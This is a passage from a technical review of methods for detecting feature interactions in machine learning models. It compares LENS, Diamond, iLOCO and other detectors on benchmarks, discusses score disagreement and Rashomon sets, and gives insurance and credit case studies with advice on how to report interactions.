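| Diamond, XGBoost | 90% | 90% | 18% / 93% | 35% / 55% |
| Diamond, network | 65% | 90% | 14% / 93% | 12% / 20% |
| H with 100 refits | 100% | 100% | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
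| iLOCO, split version | 45% | 15% | 98% / 100% | 99% / 85% |
| iLOCO, minipatches | 100% | 100% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| FAST | 30% | 60% | 85% / 100% | 48% / 100% |

With three interactions, LENS with XGBoost returned exactly the three true pairs in 19 of 20 runs and one extra pair in the other. Diamond's false share of 18% was within its target of 20%, but lowering the target to 5% reduced the share only to 17%. The refit test and the split version of iLOCO, which leaves features out, found all three pairs but returned lists averaging 74 and 399 pairs, respectively. The refit test used the normal-curve shortcut described earlier, and the false share of its list grew with the number of candidates, from 11% with 10 features to 91% with 30 and 96% with 50.

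Diamond did much worse when there were no interactions to find. In 96% of the pairs it falsely reported with XGBoost, both features had main effects. The model had spread a little of those effects over the pair, while the knockoffs had no signal to spread. Diamond's correction should close this gap in the pair count.

Diamond's cutoff would cause some errors even with perfect knockoffs. If the outcome were pure noise, the highest-scoring pair would consist of two original features a quarter of the time, because a quarter of all pairs do. With the cutoff at that pair's score, the estimated number of false pairs is zero, so Diamond would return a list. Every pair on it would be false, so the false discovery rate would be at least 25% when the target is 20%. Adding 1 to the estimated number of false pairs, as in the stricter rule for single features, would prevent this, but any list Diamond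 returned at that target would then need at least five pairs.

On the ten benchmark functions, which Diamond's paper also uses, between 7% and 10% of the pairs Diamond returned were false. LENS returned no false pairs. Of the 64 true pairs with a strength of at least 2% of the function's standard deviation, LENS found 91% with XGBoost and all of them with a network, while Diamond found 45% and 47%.

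The comparison favours LENS in some respects, because Gao and Sun ran it themselves and their 2% threshold for a pair worth finding matches the floor that LENS uses. However, LENS also found about twice as many pairs as Diamond did, both among those above 1% and among all the labelled pairs, so the threshold doesn't explain the gap. The choice of floor matters more for the designs without interactions. Gao and Sun set it in pilot runs, where 2% was the lowest value they tried that kept false pairs rare in those designs while still recovering the three interactions. With a floor of 1%, LENS would have returned a false pair in about a third of the additive runs with XGBoost and 45% of those with a network.

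Removing parts of LENS showed which ones mattered. In the design with three interactions, 51% of the pairs were false when LENS kept every pair whose strength in the first XGBoost model exceeded the minimum. Requiring the pair to be strong enough in both models lowered this only to 49%. Comparing the patterns lowered it to 1%, so most of the benefit of a second model comes from checking that it learned the same interaction, rather than checking strength alone.

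### Correlated copies and different hypotheses

The design with one interaction and two noisy copies was the hardest for every method. With XGBoost, LENS found the true pair in every run, but in 19 of 20 runs it also returned two proxy pairs, so two thirds of its list was false. The proxy pairs were about a seventh as strong as the true pair. A floor of 10% would have removed nearly all of them, but also 84% of the benchmark pairs worth finding.

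With a network, only 3% of the list was false, because the networks rarely used the copies in place of the originals. With XGBoost, Diamond returned fewer proxies than LENS, but it missed the true pair in 45% of runs, and with a network it missed the pair in 80%. Knockoffs of strongly correlated features have to resemble their originals, which may explain some of these misses.

These percentages count errors against the target function, which LENS does not test. The XGBoost proxies are real interactions in the fitted models, and the second model reproduces them above the floor, so they are correct discoveries under LENS's definition. Diamond is designed to find pairs that matter for the outcome itself, so a proxy is an error by that standard. The refit test compares the model with what would be expected if the target contained no interactions, and iLOCO tests how removing features changes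 prediction error. A list with a 5% false discovery rate under one of these definitions can contain many more errors under another.

A scientist looking for a mechanism would consider the proxies mistakes, and LENS's 5% guarantee doesn't cover them. Gao and Sun suggest, but have not tested, training the second model with a different algorithm. This might remove proxies that only one type of model learns, but it would also remove any real interaction that only one type can represent.

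## Why detectors and equally accurate models disagree

Two careful analysts can report different interactions from the same data if they apply different detectors to the same model, or the same detector to different models that predict equally well. These two causes need different remedies, so it helps to vary the detector and the model separately.

### Changing the detector

Gao and Sun compared detectors on twelve functions with known interactions. They measured Recall@15, the share of true pairs ranked in the top 15, and average precision, which also depends on how high those pairs rank.

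| Detector | Model | Recall@15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Squared H | XGBoost | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Interaction energy | Network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | Reference software | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Archipelago | Reference software | 0.77 | 0.63 |
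| SHAP-IQ | Reference software | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | Reference software | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Iterative random forests | Reference software | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Integrated Hessians adds up second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input. SHAP-IQ and Faith-Shap estimate Shapley-style interaction values from any model's predictions.

The three XGBoost detectors scored the same fitted trees, and the three network detectors scored the same fitted networks, so differences within each group come from the detectors alone. The other five results come from each method's reference software, so the model varies along with the detector. Iterative random forests, for example, train their own forests, so their score of 0.44 also reflects any interactions those forests failed to learn. That score is still far above the 0.03 or so that guessing would give on a function with 435 pairs.

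Among the better detectors, the choice of model affected recall more than the choice of detector did. Switching from XGBoost to a network raised the recall of interaction energy by 0.07. On the same models, its recall differed from that of TreeSHAP and that of Integrated Hessians by only 0.01. The ranking of detectors also depends on the metric, since Archipelago scores higher than SHAP-IQ on Recall@15 but lower on average precision.

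### Different questions, different rankings

Detectors can disagree without any of them making an error. Suppose that a tree ensemble has learned exactly

f = 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + 3x₃x₄x₅ + x₆x₇,

where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. For ArchDetect, the detector in Archipelago, take an input of ones and a baseline of minus ones. The scores for three of the pairs are:

| Pair | Interaction energy | Squared H | TreeSHAP (mean absolute value) | ArchDetect |
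|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 4 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0 | undefined | 1.5 | 9 |
| x₆ and x₇ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four rankings all differ, even though every value is exact. Averaging over x₅ cancels the three-way product in the energy, and the large main effect of x₁ lowers H for x₁ and x₂. TreeSHAP and ArchDetect both detect the product, but TreeSHAP gives each pair in the product only half of the coefficient.

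The right score depends on what it will be used for. An actuary who wants to add pairwise terms to a tariff should use energy, because no pairwise term can reproduce any part of 3x₃x₄x₅ when the features are balanced. Someone who wants to know how one prediction would change if x₃ and x₄ both changed needs a local score, because the effect depends on that row's x₅.

The measured interaction also depends on the data used for averaging. Most of the interaction between vehicle age and brand comes from new cars of brand B12. Gao and Sun weight brands by how common they are, so an insurer with fewer of these cars would measure less energy from the same model. Detectors can also disagree because one uses a classifier's logits and another its probabilities.

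Other differences in the comparison are errors. Neural Interaction Detection can report a pair of features even when the effects of the hidden units that combine them cancel out, and iterative random forests can report features that share decision paths without interacting. SHAP-IQ estimates interaction values from sampled predictions, while TreeSHAP-IQ calculates the same values from the trees, so part of the gap between 0.72 and 0.87 may be sampling error.

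When two detectors disagree about a pair, an analyst can compute the pair's four-cell contrast in a few hundred data rows. If the contrast is zero in every row, the detector that reported the pair is probably wrong about the model. Large contrasts with opposite signs suggest that the other detector missed the interaction because averaging cancelled it out. If the contrasts are small and the features have weak main effects, the pair may rank highly only because the score is a ratio.

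### Disputed answer keys

A benchmark also needs a rule for which pairs count as true. Ten of the twelve functions are the F1–F10 functions from the Neural Interaction Detection experiment, where two features count as interacting whenever they share a term of the formula. As mentioned earlier, 40 of the 104 pairs labelled this way have a strength below 2% of the function's standard deviation. Gao and Sun's results by function show that these weak pairs are concentrated in a few functions:

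| Function | Pairs labelled as true | Pairs above 2% |
|---|---|---|
| F4 | 10 | 10 |
| F6 | 8 | 2 |
| F7 | 14 | 3 |
| F9 | 15 | 4 |
| F10 | 6 | 6 |

A detector that found only the three stronger pairs in F7 would have a recall of 0.21. Recall@15 is also much stricter for some functions than for others. A perfect score on F9 requires all of the top 15 pairs to be correct, whereas a perfect score on F10 allows nine false pairs.

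In the iLOCO experiments, Little, Zheng and Allen used the opposite convention, counting x₁ and x₂ as non-interacting when the target contained x₁x₂x₃. Ranking this pair first would therefore lower a detector's score there but raise it here. Labelling pairs by measured strength avoids counting negligible interactions, but it requires choosing a measure. Gao and Sun calculate strength from the averaged surface of the true function, the same quantity that interaction energy estimates, so labels based on their measure would favour interaction energy.

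### Changing the model

The Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is within a small tolerance of the best. It takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Since nobody knows the best possible model, researchers usually compare with a trained reference model. A model f belongs to the set if

expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε,

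where ε is the tolerance.

*Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much interaction scores vary across the models in such a set. Its score is the increase in loss from shuffling both features, minus the increases from shuffling each one alone. This is the iLOCO formula with the sign reversed and shuffling in place of retraining.

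To find other models without training them, they keep the reference model and multiply its inputs by constants. A multiplier of 1.05 for age, for example, gives a new model that treats a 40-year-old as the reference model would treat a 42-year-old. The search works as follows:

1. Start with every multiplier at 1, and raise one feature's multiplier in equal steps as long as the loss stays within the tolerance.
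2. When a step goes too far, make the steps ten times smaller and continue. Stop after several such reductions.
3. Repeat the search downwards from 1, and then for every other feature.
4. For each pair, combine multipliers whose separate increases in loss add up to a chosen part of ε, and compute the interaction score of each combination.

Combining multipliers can raise the error by more than the tolerance. For example, with f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and a row where both features are 1, a multiplier of 1.05 for x₁ adds 0.01 to the squared error, and a multiplier of 1.15 for x₂ adds 0.09. These increases sum to 0.1, which just meets a tolerance of 0.1, but using both multipliers together adds 0.166. Some of the sampled models may therefore be less accurate than the definition allows.

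Multiplying the inputs also explores only a small part of the Rashomon set. If the reference model is additive, every rescaled version is additive too. If it has an interaction, only a multiplier of zero can remove it. The search can't replace x₁² with x₁x₂, although the two can be almost equally accurate when x₂ is a near-copy of x₁. Li and colleagues argue that some choice of multipliers can match any model in the Rashomon set, but their argument is about matching the model's loss, not its interactions.

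Like iLOCO, the score can be nonzero without an interaction when features are correlated. Suppose the model and the outcome both equal x₁ + x₂, where the features are standard normal with correlation ρ. With squared error, shuffling either feature adds 2 to the loss, while shuffling both independently adds 4 + 2ρ, so the score is 2ρ, or 1.8 at a correlation of 0.9. Li and colleagues also report interaction scores for a logistic regression, which normally only adds single-feature terms in logits.

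### Scores that change sign

Their main experiment used data on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending. The reference model was a neural network with six features, and the tolerance was 0.05. They compared their search with two alternatives: retraining the network from new random weights, and changing its trained weights in directions chosen to raise the loss. The table gives the range of scores for four of the 15 pairs, multiplied by 10,000:

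| Pair | New random weights | Changed weights | Rescaled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and current charge | −0.20 to 0.16 | −3.5 to 2.1 | −136 to 37 |
| Juvenile crime and current charge | −0.21 to 0.23 | −2.2 to 5.0 | −92 to 6.9 |
| Race and prior offences | −0.12 to 0.18 | −2.9 to 2.3 | −15 to 67 |
| Age and race | −0.08 to 0.06 | −2.6 to 1.1 | −8.9 to 21 |

With all three methods, the range crossed zero for all 15 pairs. Li and colleagues present the wider ranges as an advantage of their search. For gender and current charge, the range from rescaled inputs was nearly 500 times as wide as the one from new random weights. But this also means the scores barely differed across networks produced by ordinary retraining, and all were close to zero. Large scores appeared only in models altered to use up the tolerance.

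That tolerance was large relative to the scores. The models could differ in loss by 0.05, while the largest score in either direction was 0.0136. The set can therefore easily include models that rely on an interaction and others that don't. Such a range shows which scores the chosen tolerance permits. It is not a confidence interval and doesn't indicate which scores are more plausible.

A range can also be too wide to identify true interactions. In a simulation with 40 features, Li and colleagues started from an accurate network but detected its interactions with an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Every pair's range extended past the detection threshold. They concluded that some model in the set always contains the interaction, but one of the four pairs they plotted does not interact in the target function.

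They also modelled 360 battery materials. When they predicted the induced charge, the ranges were wide for pairs that included the type of inserted ion. They consider this plausible because the ions cause the charge.

### Which models count as equally good

Three of the same researchers, Li, Barnard and Deng, later developed a more general search in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024). It shifts the inputs as well as rescaling them, and moves one feature at a time until the loss reaches the tolerance. They compared it with TreeFARMS, which lists every sufficiently accurate small decision tree, and with three other methods. On the Broward County data, TreeFARMS found the widest total range of scores for single features, and the new search found the widest for pairs of features. Finding more models didn't necessarily give a wider range, because many of them had nearly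 the same scores.

Which models qualified as equally accurate depended on the reference model and the accuracy metric. On two datasets, one method's logistic regressions were all more than 1% worse than the best available model, so none qualified at a 1% tolerance. In a test of the metric using the formula for the roots of a quadratic equation, two neural networks and a random forest all passed a threshold of 0.95 for explained variation, but the forest would have exceeded a limit of 0.03 on mean absolute error.

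The quadratic test also shows that the interaction score can miss an interaction even when the model is exact. The roots of ax² + bx + c = 0 contain the term √(b² − 4ac), in which b and c interact. Their score, calculated from the exact formula, was −0.18 with a standard error of 0.30, which is indistinguishable from zero. A range around that score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model contains the interaction.

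A newer version of this work, *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng), reports similar or wider ranges with up to about 100 times fewer models than exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS. Finding contrasting models therefore takes less computation, but the analyst still has to choose the tolerance.

The same problem affects single features. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends Rashomon sets to several types of model. Among its near-optimal decision trees, having more than three prior offences and having no prior offences each ranged in importance from none to the highest of any feature. These two features carry overlapping information, so a tree can often use one in place of the other.

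### Two lists of insurance interactions

Studies of French motor insurance show how such choices affect published results. Schelldorfer and Wüthrich identified five interactions in *Nesting classical actuarial models into neural networks* (2019). Havrylenko and Heger automated the search for interactions to add to a tariff in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022). Gao and Sun took a second list from that later study, the five pairs with a nonzero H in its boosted model. The two lists share only two pairs. Two random lists of five from the 36 possible pairs would share at least two about 13% of the time, so the overlap alone is weak evidence that the studies found the same structure.

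Eleven pairs entered the LENS list in at least four of five data splits, and they include all eight pairs from the two studies:

| Pair | Reported by | Splits with LENS | Average rank by energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and brand | Schelldorfer and Wüthrich | 5 | 1.0 |
| Driver age and bonus-malus | Both | 5 | 2.2 |
| Driver age and region | Havrylenko and Heger | 5 | 4.4 |
| Vehicle age and fuel | Both | 5 | 11.4 |
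| Vehicle power and vehicle age | Schelldorfer and Wüthrich | 5 | 13.0 |
| Vehicle power and driver age | Neither | 5 | 19.6 |
| Brand and fuel | Neither | 5 | 20.0 |
| Vehicle age and bonus-malus | Havrylenko and Heger | 4 | 5.2 |
| Bonus-malus and brand | Havrylenko and Heger | 4 | 8.6 |
| Driver age and brand | Neither | 4 | 9.2 |
| Vehicle power and brand | Schelldorfer and Wüthrich | 4 | 14.6 |

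(Bonus-malus is a scale of discounts and surcharges based on past claims.)

A random list of eleven pairs would contain all eight published pairs about once in 180,000 draws. The studies therefore seem to disagree mostly because both lists are incomplete, rather than because one is wrong. But all three analyses used the same public data, so their agreement doesn't show that these interactions would appear in another insurer's data.

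The table also shows that the strongest pairs are not always the most repeatable. Brand and fuel ranked only 20th on average, but the second model reproduced 99% of the pattern. Vehicle age and region averaged between fourth and fifth, but LENS never kept the pair. Havrylenko and Heger's neural network ranked some regional pairs high, and their selection procedure selected bonus-malus and region, which LENS kept in only one split. Two models in the same study therefore produced different pairs.

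The amount of data also affects the list. With 20,000 policies per model, LENS kept an average of 6.6 pairs, compared with 12 on the full data. When the same number of pairs were chosen by energy, an average of only two were also on the LENS list, and the energy pairs gave worse predictions when added to an additive model. A pair may be missing from a list based on little data because it was too weak to confirm.

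### Unstable lists on credit data

Gao and Sun tested LENS on two credit datasets, one covering 10,459 applications and the other 30,000 card holders. They compared the lists of feature pairs from different splits using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pairs two lists share divided by the number of distinct pairs across the two lists. Identical lists would score 1, but the average was 0.05 for the applications and 0.21 for the card holders. In the applications data, no pair appeared in more than two of the five lists.

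Flexible models predicted no better than additive ones here, so there was little sign of strong interactions to find. Small changes in the data can then decide which weak pairs pass the threshold, so the instability doesn't mean that LENS failed. An analyst who had used only one split would have had a short list and no indication that another split would give a different one.

The card-holder lists had more in common than the figure of 0.21 suggests. The latest month's repayment status appeared in 16 of the 26 selections, with various partners, and its interaction with the latest bill amount was on all five lists. The partners may have varied because the dataset contains bills and repayments for several months, and such features tend to be correlated. It would be safer for an analyst to report that the effect of repayment status depends on other features than to name all of them.

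### What agreement shows

Agreement between detectors is weak evidence about the target function if they were all run on the same model. The three-leaf tree described earlier equals 3x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, although its target, 3x₁ + 2x₂, is additive. Interaction energy, TreeSHAP and ArchDetect all give the pair a score of 1. That score is correct for the tree, but running more detectors on it would not reveal that the target has no interaction.

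What agreement can rule out depends on what the analyst changed:

| What changes | What agreement makes less likely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | An error in one detector | Anything the model learned wrongly |
| Random seed | An accident of one training run | Noise in the data, bias of the algorithm |
| Training data | Noise in one sample | Bias of the algorithm, proxy pairs |
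| Type of model | Bias of one algorithm | Noise in the shared data |
| Training data and type of model | Noise in one sample and bias of one algorithm | Bias that both algorithms share |

Disagreement is also easier to interpret when only one thing has changed. If a pair disappears when the random seed changes, the data probably do not determine whether those features interact. If it disappears only when the type of model changes, the interaction may be an artifact of one type, or the other type may be unable to represent it.

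Researchers who can choose among accurate models can also pick the one with the most convenient explanation, a practice known as x-hacking. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) studied this risk for single features on 28 datasets. They trained models with two automated tools, AutoGluon and H2O, and measured how close each tool's near-optimal models came to agreeing on at least one important feature. AutoGluon's models usually agreed on at least one, while H2O's disagreed much more often.

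Part of that difference may come from the detector. Woźnica and colleagues measured importance in most models by shuffling features, but for H2O's neural networks they used the networks' weights. Their measure of disagreement can also understate it, because the measure is zero whenever all the models agree on one feature, even if they disagree about the rest.

### Reporting an interaction

These results suggest the following procedure:

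1. State whether the claim concerns the fitted model, retrained models or the target function, and give the output scale.
2. Choose the models, the detector and the accuracy tolerance before looking at any interactions.
3. Compare the model's accuracy with that of an additive model. If they are equal, report this first.
4. Give each pair's interaction energy, along with a score that does not average out opposite signs. Where the two disagree, look at the contrasts in individual rows.
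5. Retrain on separate data, and then with a different type of model. Compare the patterns, not just the scores.
6. Report how many pairs were candidates, correct for multiple testing, and list the strong pairs that failed to replicate.

The fifth step needs more than one number per pair. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that give the range or distribution of a feature's importance over a Rashomon set, in the hope that some of the models reflect the process behind the data. Analysts can do the same for interactions, provided they report the tolerance and how they found the models.

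In the insurance example, a report would list the pair vehicle age and region as well as the pair vehicle age and brand, and note that the second model reproduced little of the region pattern. The note would warn other analysts who find vehicle age and region near the top of their own rankings.
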